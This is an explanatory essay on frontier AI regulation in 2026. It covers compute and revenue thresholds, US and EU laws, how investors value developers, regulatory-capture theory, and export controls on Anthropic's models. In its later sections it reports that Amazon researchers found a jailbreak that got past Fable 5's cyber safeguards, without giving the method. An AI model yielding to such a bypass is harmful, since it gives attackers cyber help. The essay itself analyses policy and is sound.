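# AI developers' incentives to resist regulation, and what controlled-technology status would do to their valuations

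## What AI regulation asks of developers, and how developers are valued

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, mostly out of concern that a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems. Developers supply much of the evidence that legislators and regulators use to write and apply the rules. The rules also affect developers' earnings, so a developer giving its expert opinion of a bill has a financial interest in it.

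Regulation affects a developer's finances most directly when a government treats its AI model as controlled technology, which a company may not pass to some or all foreigners without a licence. The developer can then lose customers overnight. Judging how much any rule matters to a developer, and so how much weight the developer's opinion deserves, requires knowing how a law comes to cover a company and how investors value that company.

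### Categories and thresholds

Most AI laws create a regulatory category, a legal class that carries duties or limits, and set a threshold that decides which models or developers it covers. The European Union's AI Act has a category for models with "systemic risk", and California has one for a "large frontier developer". Thresholds can be based on the computing power used to develop a model, what the model can do, the size of the company or who the users are.

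AI regulation usually starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counted any later fine-tuning towards the total.

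Legislators like compute because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is a rough measure of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, about when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it had learned to work through a problem before answering, yet it almost certainly fell below that threshold. Operations are also hard to count. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computing that produced synthetic training data, or count a stretch of training twice if the run crashes and repeats it from a checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to exploit such ambiguities to keep models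 just under a threshold.

A low compute threshold draws the opposite complaint. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that set the threshold at 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected it to cover far smaller startups eventually. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year.

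A threshold can instead depend on a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a version of this. It would require a large developer to set its own risk thresholds, assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a "catastrophic risk", and review the results before deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

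Company size is the third kind of threshold, and its purpose is to spare small firms. California's SB 53, as the governor signed it in 2025, keeps its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue alone has an obvious hole, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute's blog, calls the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has raised a great deal of money and sells nothing. The July FRONTIER text dealt with this by putting a compute line at the bottom and adding a test of spending above it:

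| Category in the July 2026 FRONTIER text | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
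| Very large frontier developer | The same tests at $5 billion and $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

According to the post, roughly five companies would be in the top category. A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up, so a company with no sales would stay in the lowest category however much it spent. The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

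The fourth kind of threshold concerns who uses a model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department had reversed its ban on Fable 5 by the start of July. It had issued the order under export-control law, and could have done the same for a model of any size from a company of any size.

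### The law in December 2026

Europe has the most developed AI statute of any Western jurisdiction. The AI Act's transparency duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess those risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July 2026 that regulators would gain the power to enforce these duties on 2 August. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

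In the United States, the binding AI statutes are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. SB 53 requires the leading companies to publish safety documents and report severe incidents to the state's emergency office, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

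Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Since then the proposals have become tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

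- The FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan has revised since July, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

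Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a sponsor from each party. All three will lapse if they are not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

Even without a federal statute, developers face federal executive action as well as state regulation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of models' cyber capabilities before release, and the order to Anthropic followed ten days later. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer considering a bill is therefore comparing it with considerable executive discretion as well as with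 no rule, and some may prefer a statute they can read in advance.

### How investors value a developer

A share in a company is a claim on its future profits. Investors discount distant profits, meaning they pay less for them than for near ones, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and because the profits may never come. If investors want a return of *r* a year, a profit of *C* that arrives in *t* years is worth *C* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. At 10% a year, $100 due in five years is worth about $62 now.

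This year's profits are a fair guide to the value of an established manufacturer, but they are little help in valuing a frontier developer, which spends heavily first while investors hope for large profits later. Safe Superintelligence is the extreme case, because its entire value, which the Canary Institute post put at $32 billion, rests on hoped-for future profits.

Suppose a hypothetical developer breaks even for four years, earns $10 billion in the fifth, and then increases its profit by 4% a year forever. If investors require a 10% annual return, the developer is worth about $114 billion today, and about 71% of that comes from profits more than ten years away. The table shows how different changes would affect this value.

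| Change | Value today | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $113.8 billion | |
| Compliance costs $100 million a year, starting next year | $112.8 billion | −0.9% |
| All profits arrive one year later | $103.5 billion | −9.1% |
| Investors see more risk and want 11% | $94.1 billion | −17.3% |
| The company loses a fifth of its profits for good | $91.1 billion | −20.0% |

The figures are made up, but most reasonable changes to them would leave the rows in the same order. Paperwork costs a developer less than delay, and delay costs less than a market that stays closed. A rule can also lower a developer's valuation even if the developer loses no customers, because investors who are less sure of the future may want a higher return for holding the shares.

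Investors price in a rule before it passes. If they see a 25% chance that Congress will enact the rule in the last row, they should already be paying about 5% less for the developer's shares. If the developer's lobbyists could cut that chance to 15%, the shares would gain about $2.3 billion in total value, far more than a lobbying campaign is likely to cost. By the same calculation, the shares would gain value if lobbyists raised the chance of a rule that would bring the company business.

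### The developer as its own examiner

Test results can affect both how a developer is regulated and how it is valued. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold may argue that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risk, and it would naturally use capability evaluations as evidence. Under the July FRONTIER text, the developer would both choose the capability thresholds and assess its models against them. A result that keeps a model in a lighter category can be worth a lot of money to the company that produces it. This incentive can affect results even if no one falsifies anything, because scores also depend on which tests the developer picks and how hard its testers try.

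There is still a serious case for leaving much of the testing with developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, points out that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that governments which act too early may lock in bad rules. It proposes letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. (The report notes that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, at OpenAI.) In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations (ARI, 2026) take the opposite view. They want binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

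The July FRONTIER text takes a middle position. It would let a developer pay its auditor but bar either from having a financial interest in the other. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but leave a milder one, because the developer would still choose its auditor. Government evaluators like those in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on the developer for their fees, but they would still need its cooperation and some of its expertise.

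### Opposing rules and asking for them

An AI developer may resist all regulation, resist one rule while accepting others, or seek a rule, and the same developer can move between these positions within months.

One argument against nearly any domestic rule is that America cannot slow down because China will not. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the leading American labs made this argument for years, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yet in June 2026 Amodei endorsed binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. So a company that has used the argument does not necessarily oppose all regulation.

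A developer's resistance to a particular rule is often consistent with the arithmetic above. A developer that publishes safety reports without complaint may fight a licensing bill because the reports cost it a little each year, while a slow licence could delay everything it sells. It may also sincerely think that licensing is bad policy, and the arithmetic does not distinguish between the two motives.

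Some developers now ask for regulation. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Anthropic, for example, drafted a bill that would regulate frontier developers, including itself. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. On that reading, Anthropic was also resisting stricter regulation by proposing its own bill.

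What a developer supports by endorsing the FRONTIER Act depends on the version. The July bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsor's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. A developer that endorsed it was therefore endorsing the removal of much of those three laws along with the new federal duties. The December revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so a developer can endorse it without endorsing that removal.

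## Which rules cost a developer money and which bring it money

A developer's financial interest in a rule is the difference between the company's value under that rule and its value under the most likely alternative. In the United States, that alternative is now a mix of state laws and executive orders.

### How a rule costs a developer money

Compliance is the easiest cost to estimate, and for a frontier developer it is usually small. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of the heaviest duties then under negotiation for general-purpose models: extra staff for internal testing, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. Together these would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶, or 1.34% and 0.07% of what each model cost to build. The Future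 Society wanted stricter rules, and the EU later adopted a different text, but even a bill ten times higher would be only about 0.7% of the cost of building the larger model.

Critics of regulation produce fairly similar figures. A writer at the think tank AEI who opposes New York's RAISE Act used several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with it in the first year. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. The method is rough, but at $200 an hour even the top estimate comes to $562,000, about 0.1% of the Act's $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The Act also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

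Compliance costs look much higher as a percentage of a small project's budget. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost a company up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. The euro amount is lower than The Future Society's, so the percentage is presumably high because most AI projects cost far less than a frontier model.

A transparency duty can cost a developer far more than staff time if it exposes trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly support independent evaluators but sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but the information a company most wants to protect can be what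 an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. A transparency bill's exemptions for confidential material may therefore matter more to a developer than the reports the bill requires.

Delay is more expensive. If the hypothetical developer worth $113.8 billion received all its profits 30 days late, it would lose about $0.9 billion in value, nearly as much as from paying $100 million a year in compliance costs forever. That estimate assumes its rivals wait too. If one of them released a similar model during those 30 days, some customers would switch and might not come back.

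Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that companies have such strong incentives to launch quickly that any check before release will come under pressure and may be rushed. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. These should also cost developers less, because a review on a fixed schedule need not delay a launch.

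Losing a market altogether is worse still, and the damage can outlast the rule, because a foreign customer that has lost a model overnight may then keep a non-American one in reserve. After the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised officials for being ready to cut off every foreign user of the leading American models "arbitrarily and abruptly". Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes him and describes how such decisions undermine the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad.

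Liability is the hardest cost to price because a catastrophe could produce claims with no obvious ceiling. Developers might accept a good deal of oversight to escape it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed letting a developer opt in to supervision by a government-authorised private body in return for protection from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over what its users do with a model. The scheme works only if developers value the protection more than they dislike the supervision. When a developer endorses an oversight bill, it is worth checking whether the bill also limits its liability.

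### How a rule can bring a developer money

George Stigler gave the best-known account of why companies might want regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, an outcome economists now call regulatory capture. Stigler listed four things an industry may seek from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, policies that suppress substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. He thought an industry would usually prefer entry control to money, because new companies would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

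In AI, a slow and costly licence could keep out new rivals, restrictions on open-weight models could suppress a substitute, and public support for power stations could make a complement cheaper. Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get through politics, which is slow, lets outsiders into the industry's decisions, and gives small companies more influence than the market does. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for instance, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The revenue thresholds in AI laws similarly favour small companies.

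Stigler admitted that some regulations hurt the industries they cover, but he treated these as exceptions. That is the weakest part of the theory, and even a ProMarket essay that admires his article lists its famous line as the first example of overclaiming. Conversable Economist (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety and also favour large firms. For example, the Food and Drug Administration requires proof that a drug is safe and effective, which a big company can afford to provide more easily than a small one. Peltzman's version suits AI better because it allows a testing law to be both useful and profitable for the developers that can pass the tests.

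Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that a rule that enriches a few companies can win public support when another group backs it on moral grounds. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors. Regulators were also content, since the laws were easy to administer.

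In Yandle's story, the Baptists and the bootleggers are separate groups. In AI, safety campaigners most resemble the Baptists, and a developer that would profit from a licensing law most resembles the bootleggers, but the people who run that developer may also fear a catastrophe and think the law would prevent it. The fact that they would profit doesn't show that their fear is fake or that the law is bad, just as the bootleggers' support for Sunday closing didn't settle whether it reduced drinking.

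Stigler and Yandle explain why a company might want a rule, but a legislator also needs to know whether a given rule would make the company money. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can profit by making its competitors' production more expensive, even if all of them stay in business. Unlike a price war, this need not cost the company anything in the meantime. Their most relevant example here is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

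A year later Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out when a company gains from regulation. Suppose it sells *x* units at price *p* and each costs *AC* on average, so that its profit is (*p* − *AC*) × *x*. Holding its output fixed, it gains only if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. In a competitive market where all producers respond to price equally, the price rises by

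rise in marginal cost / (1 + *ε*_D / *ε*_S)

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, averaged here across the market. The elasticities *ε*_D and *ε*_S measure how strongly customers and producers respond to a change in price.

Suppose a rule adds $4 to the marginal cost of serving a customer. If supply and demand are equally elastic, the price rises by $2, so a developer whose average cost rises by $1 gains and one whose average cost rises by $4 loses. If customers are four times as responsive to price as producers, the price rises by only 80 cents and both developers lose.

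For AI, the formula gives little support to the view that every safety rule is a disguised barrier to entry. A safety report costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of serving one more. It will therefore hardly raise prices, and the developer will have to bear the expense unless it keeps a new competitor out. Prices also can't rise much if customers can easily switch to a cheap open-weight model that the rule does not cover.

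A rule that open-weight developers cannot obey could benefit their closed competitors. Ball notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that they cannot guarantee safeguards because anyone with the weights can remove them. If a law required every developer to do both, a closed developer that already did so would pay little, while an open-weight competitor might have to leave the market. Such a law would closely match Salop and Scheffman's mandatory standard.

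High fixed costs could also protect large developers from small ones. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that only large labs may be able to bear heavy compliance costs, and Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents. In The Future Society's figures, the burden as a share of investment was about 19 times heavier for the smaller model. But thresholds can prevent this. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that New York's law uses the same revenue threshold as California's, so either law would be a poor way for a large company to burden start-ups.

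CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such a law adds little cost for a company that already publishes a safety framework, but a company that doesn't has to start publishing one. A developer that already does so could therefore use the law against a large competitor that doesn't.

Salop and colleagues offer a sensible test for all these cases. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to profit a company that supports it, raising rivals' costs can be ruled out as the company's motive, although this does not prove that the rule serves the public. They also found that a group of companies can sometimes gain from a rule that raises their own costs, because the rule makes them cut output as a cartel would. A rule that slowed every frontier developer might have a similar effect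 if it let them all spend less on racing one another, but nobody has shown that it would.

Some rules can benefit a developer without hurting its rivals. Customers may trust a product more if an outsider has checked it, and a careful developer has reason to want its competitors checked too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that skimps on safety keeps the savings but shares the resulting loss of trust with its competitors, so a common rule can leave all of them better off.

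A single federal law would also spare developers from following several state ones. The saving today is probably modest, because New York's law is now so close to California's. Protection from stricter state laws in the future may be worth more, and a developer can want it even if it has no complaint about the laws already in force.

### Do technology companies lobby for barriers?

In his paper, Ball replied directly to the capture theory as it applies to AI. He wrote that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". He worried more that other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, might use a central AI regulator to hold back products that threaten their work.

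Ball's evidence is thin, consisting of a footnote that cites Lina Khan's article on how Amazon grew by steering around antitrust law. He uses the example to distinguish exploiting existing rules from asking for new ones, but one company's conduct cannot show how often the industry has asked for new rules. Ball also accepts, on the same pages, that regulated companies often shape rules to suit themselves and that regulators find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise.

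Events in May 2026 support his view more than the footnote's. According to Fortune (2026), technology billionaires helped persuade President Trump to postpone an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing. Companies seeking protection from competition might have welcomed a test that they could afford more easily than start-ups could, but these opponents wanted no test at all.

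However, Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic argued that same month for stricter export controls to strengthen American leadership in AI. Such controls hold back Chinese developers, and Stigler counted the protective tariff as a form of entry control. There is also a serious national security argument for export controls, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its request, but this is still a case of a frontier developer lobbying for a rule that would handicap its rivals.

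*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another. Such a body could raise safety standards, but it could also keep newcomers out if its founders set tests they could not pass or fees they could not afford. Its rules do not exist yet, so they cannot be judged.

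Ball's generalisation is therefore a reasonable starting point for the older internet companies but a weak one for frontier developers. A social network had little to gain from a licence to operate. Frontier developers could gain more, because there are few of them, they face cheaper open-weight substitutes, and governments are now asking them to help design the tests.

### Who gains from which rule

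The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of company and four kinds of rule. Its entries are inferences from how each kind of company earns money, and the entries for the chipmaker and the venture investor have no other evidence behind them. Individual firms may well take other positions.

| | Transparency duties | Pre-release approval | Liability | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier developer | Small cost; some gain in trust | Large loss if slow; gain if rivals cannot pass | Possibly very large loss, unless the law limits it | Loss if they cover its models; gain if they hold back foreign rivals |
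| Open-weight developer | Small cost | Severe loss if approval depends on controlling use | Severe loss, since users can remove safeguards | Severe loss, since anyone abroad can download the model |
| Chipmaker | Almost no effect | Loss if developers train fewer models | Little direct effect | Large loss if they cover chips |
| Cloud company that invests in a developer and competes with it | Small cost; useful information about rivals | Loss on its stake and hosting; gain if its own models pass first | Loss if courts also hold hosts responsible | Loss of foreign hosting; gain if they cover only the rival |
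| Venture investor in start-ups | No effect below the threshold | Loss if start-ups run out of money waiting | Loss, since start-ups cannot pay large claims | Loss of foreign sales; gain if they cover only large rivals |

As the export control column shows, it means little that an AI company "supports export controls" unless we know which technology the controls would cover and whose customers would lose it. A closed developer can consistently want controls on what China may buy and fear controls on what the developer itself may sell.

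The cloud company's interests conflict the most. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, hosts its models and also develops its own. Amazon warned the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) that led to the order against Anthropic. It stood to lose from the order as an investor and host, but to gain as a competitor. The table cannot show which of these interests influenced Amazon, or whether the jailbreak simply alarmed its executives.

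### The request for formal rules in June 2026

The industry's view of regulation shifted within weeks of the lobbying in May. Trump signed a voluntary testing order after all, and the order against Anthropic soon followed. Later in June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its newest model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners.

By the end of June, executives at frontier developers were telling Politico that this case-by-case approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed (story summarised in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation*, 2026). One executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents leading AI companies, saw "a real need for a formal process" and wanted Washington to put a framework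 into an executive order or statute.

Silicon Valley donors had backed Trump because they expected deregulation, and the industry then asked for rules. This is ironic, but easy to overstate. The executives are anonymous, so nobody can check how many of them were donors. Saif Khan, who estimated that the government had imposed "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", had served in Biden's Commerce Department and had his own reasons to prefer the earlier policy. Ball, who was by then about to join OpenAI, called the administration's worries "100 percent legitimate" and its response a likely overreaction.

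Other reports support the complaint about unpredictability. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes interventions against individual companies and few published standards to guide other companies. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), even the voluntary review was backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the Anthropic case who thought an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have averted the controls.

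Companies were also afraid to complain. Industry representatives told Politico that pressing the White House too hard might bring export controls or other retaliation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* identifies the same danger in any powerful AI regulator, which could punish labs that fall out of political favour. When developers fear retaliation, their public silence is poor evidence that they are content with the rules.

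### Wanting certainty and wanting strict rules

A developer that asks for a formal framework wants predictable rules, but not necessarily strict ones. No developer would ask for a permanent ban on new models, even though such a ban would be perfectly predictable.

Certainty can still be worth a lot. If investors wanted an 11% return instead of 10%, the hypothetical developer would lose as much value as if it paid about $2 billion a year in compliance costs forever. A clear rule that prevented that increase would therefore be worth having even if complying cost nearly $2 billion a year. The real effect is probably smaller, because investors who own shares in many companies can spread a risk that affects only one of them and may not demand the whole extra point. Even a quarter of the effect would justify compliance costs far above The Future Society's estimates.

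But the developer would prefer to get the same certainty at a lower cost. Once the government agrees to write a rule, a company that sincerely asked for one will probably still lobby for light duties and a short deadline for decisions. The request for a framework shows only that the company prefers some formal rule to case-by-case orders. How strict a rule it wants becomes clear later, from the amendments it seeks.

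In this case the public could not see the amendments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the administration's testing framework and submitted amendments in late July, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) relayed in August. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the contents or when companies would start using it.

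## How an AI model becomes a controlled technology

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers "dual-use" technology, meaning civilian products that could also serve an army, a terrorist group or a weapons programme. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can make a model a controlled technology by adding it to a public list or by writing privately to its developer. Either way, the deemed-export rule extends the control to foreigners in the United States, including the developer's foreign staff.

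### A public listing

The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number, which exporters look up to find out whether they need a licence. The Commerce Department has put very little AI software on the list. Before controlling an emerging technology, the department must consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would stop the technology from spreading. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that this is why officials have mostly restricted hardware.

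Commerce came closest to listing AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a classification for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026). Commerce therefore had no existing classification for Anthropic's models a year later.

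A listing applies to every company with a similar product, so a developer that dislikes it at least knows that its rivals face it too. Companies can also read the listing and lobby over its wording.

### A private letter

An is-informed letter is a confidential notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before announcing a broader public restriction.

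Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that BIS can send an is-informed letter without formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). All three help to review applications for export licences, so by his account, fewer departments have to approve a licence requirement imposed by letter than help to review an application for the licence.

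A letter can be worse for a developer than a listing with identical terms, because its rivals receive no letter and can sell to the customers the developer has to turn away.

### The developer's foreign staff

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not considered foreign persons. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens the weights of a controlled model in San Francisco, the law treats the developer as having exported them to India.

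Frontier developers employ many foreign engineers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Over time, it could also make foreign researchers hard to recruit.

The rule can also affect a developer's American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients that they might make deemed exports themselves if their foreign employees could reach a controlled model, even through an internal tool that sends it requests automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the firm advised them to find every such connection and be ready to switch it off. An American company with a few foreign programmers might reasonably decide that a controlled model is not worth the trouble.

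### Whether using a model counts as an export

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send a prompt over the internet, the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and an answer comes back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control, and the developer's losses depend heavily on which one it chooses:

| What Commerce controls | Who loses access | Legal basis |
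|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, but not ordinary users | Fairly clear, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, if an output is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, since remote use may not be an export |

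The case against treating use as an export is strong. A person who uses Fable 5 through a website does not see its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology does not "release" it. BIS has also issued several advisory opinions since 2009 that leave cloud services outside its controls, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

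Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy works only if distillation is similarly laborious, and Anthropic's complaints suggest that it may be much easier.

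Congress may settle whether export controls cover remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not give BIS that power. The bill is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud, but IAPS notes that it could also change how BIS treats access to AI models. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). A developer that sells access to its models has an interest in the bill's definitions, even if it strongly supports keeping chips from China.

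Even with a good legal argument, a developer could not count on winning in court, because courts tend to uphold agencies' decisions about exports, according to Cremean. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. According to the Harvard essay, this exemption might have helped Anthropic, but it seems to fit open-weight models better, since anyone can download them. If courts agreed, developers of open-weight models would have some protection from export controls, at least for models they had already published, while closed developers would not.

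### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. According to Fortune (2026), he mentioned the jailbreak, the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Amazon would not confirm this. In a Reuters story carried by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, an Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice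 on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

Kessler later insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true, since Jassy may have alerted officials who then made up their own minds. They had only about a day to do so, but the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

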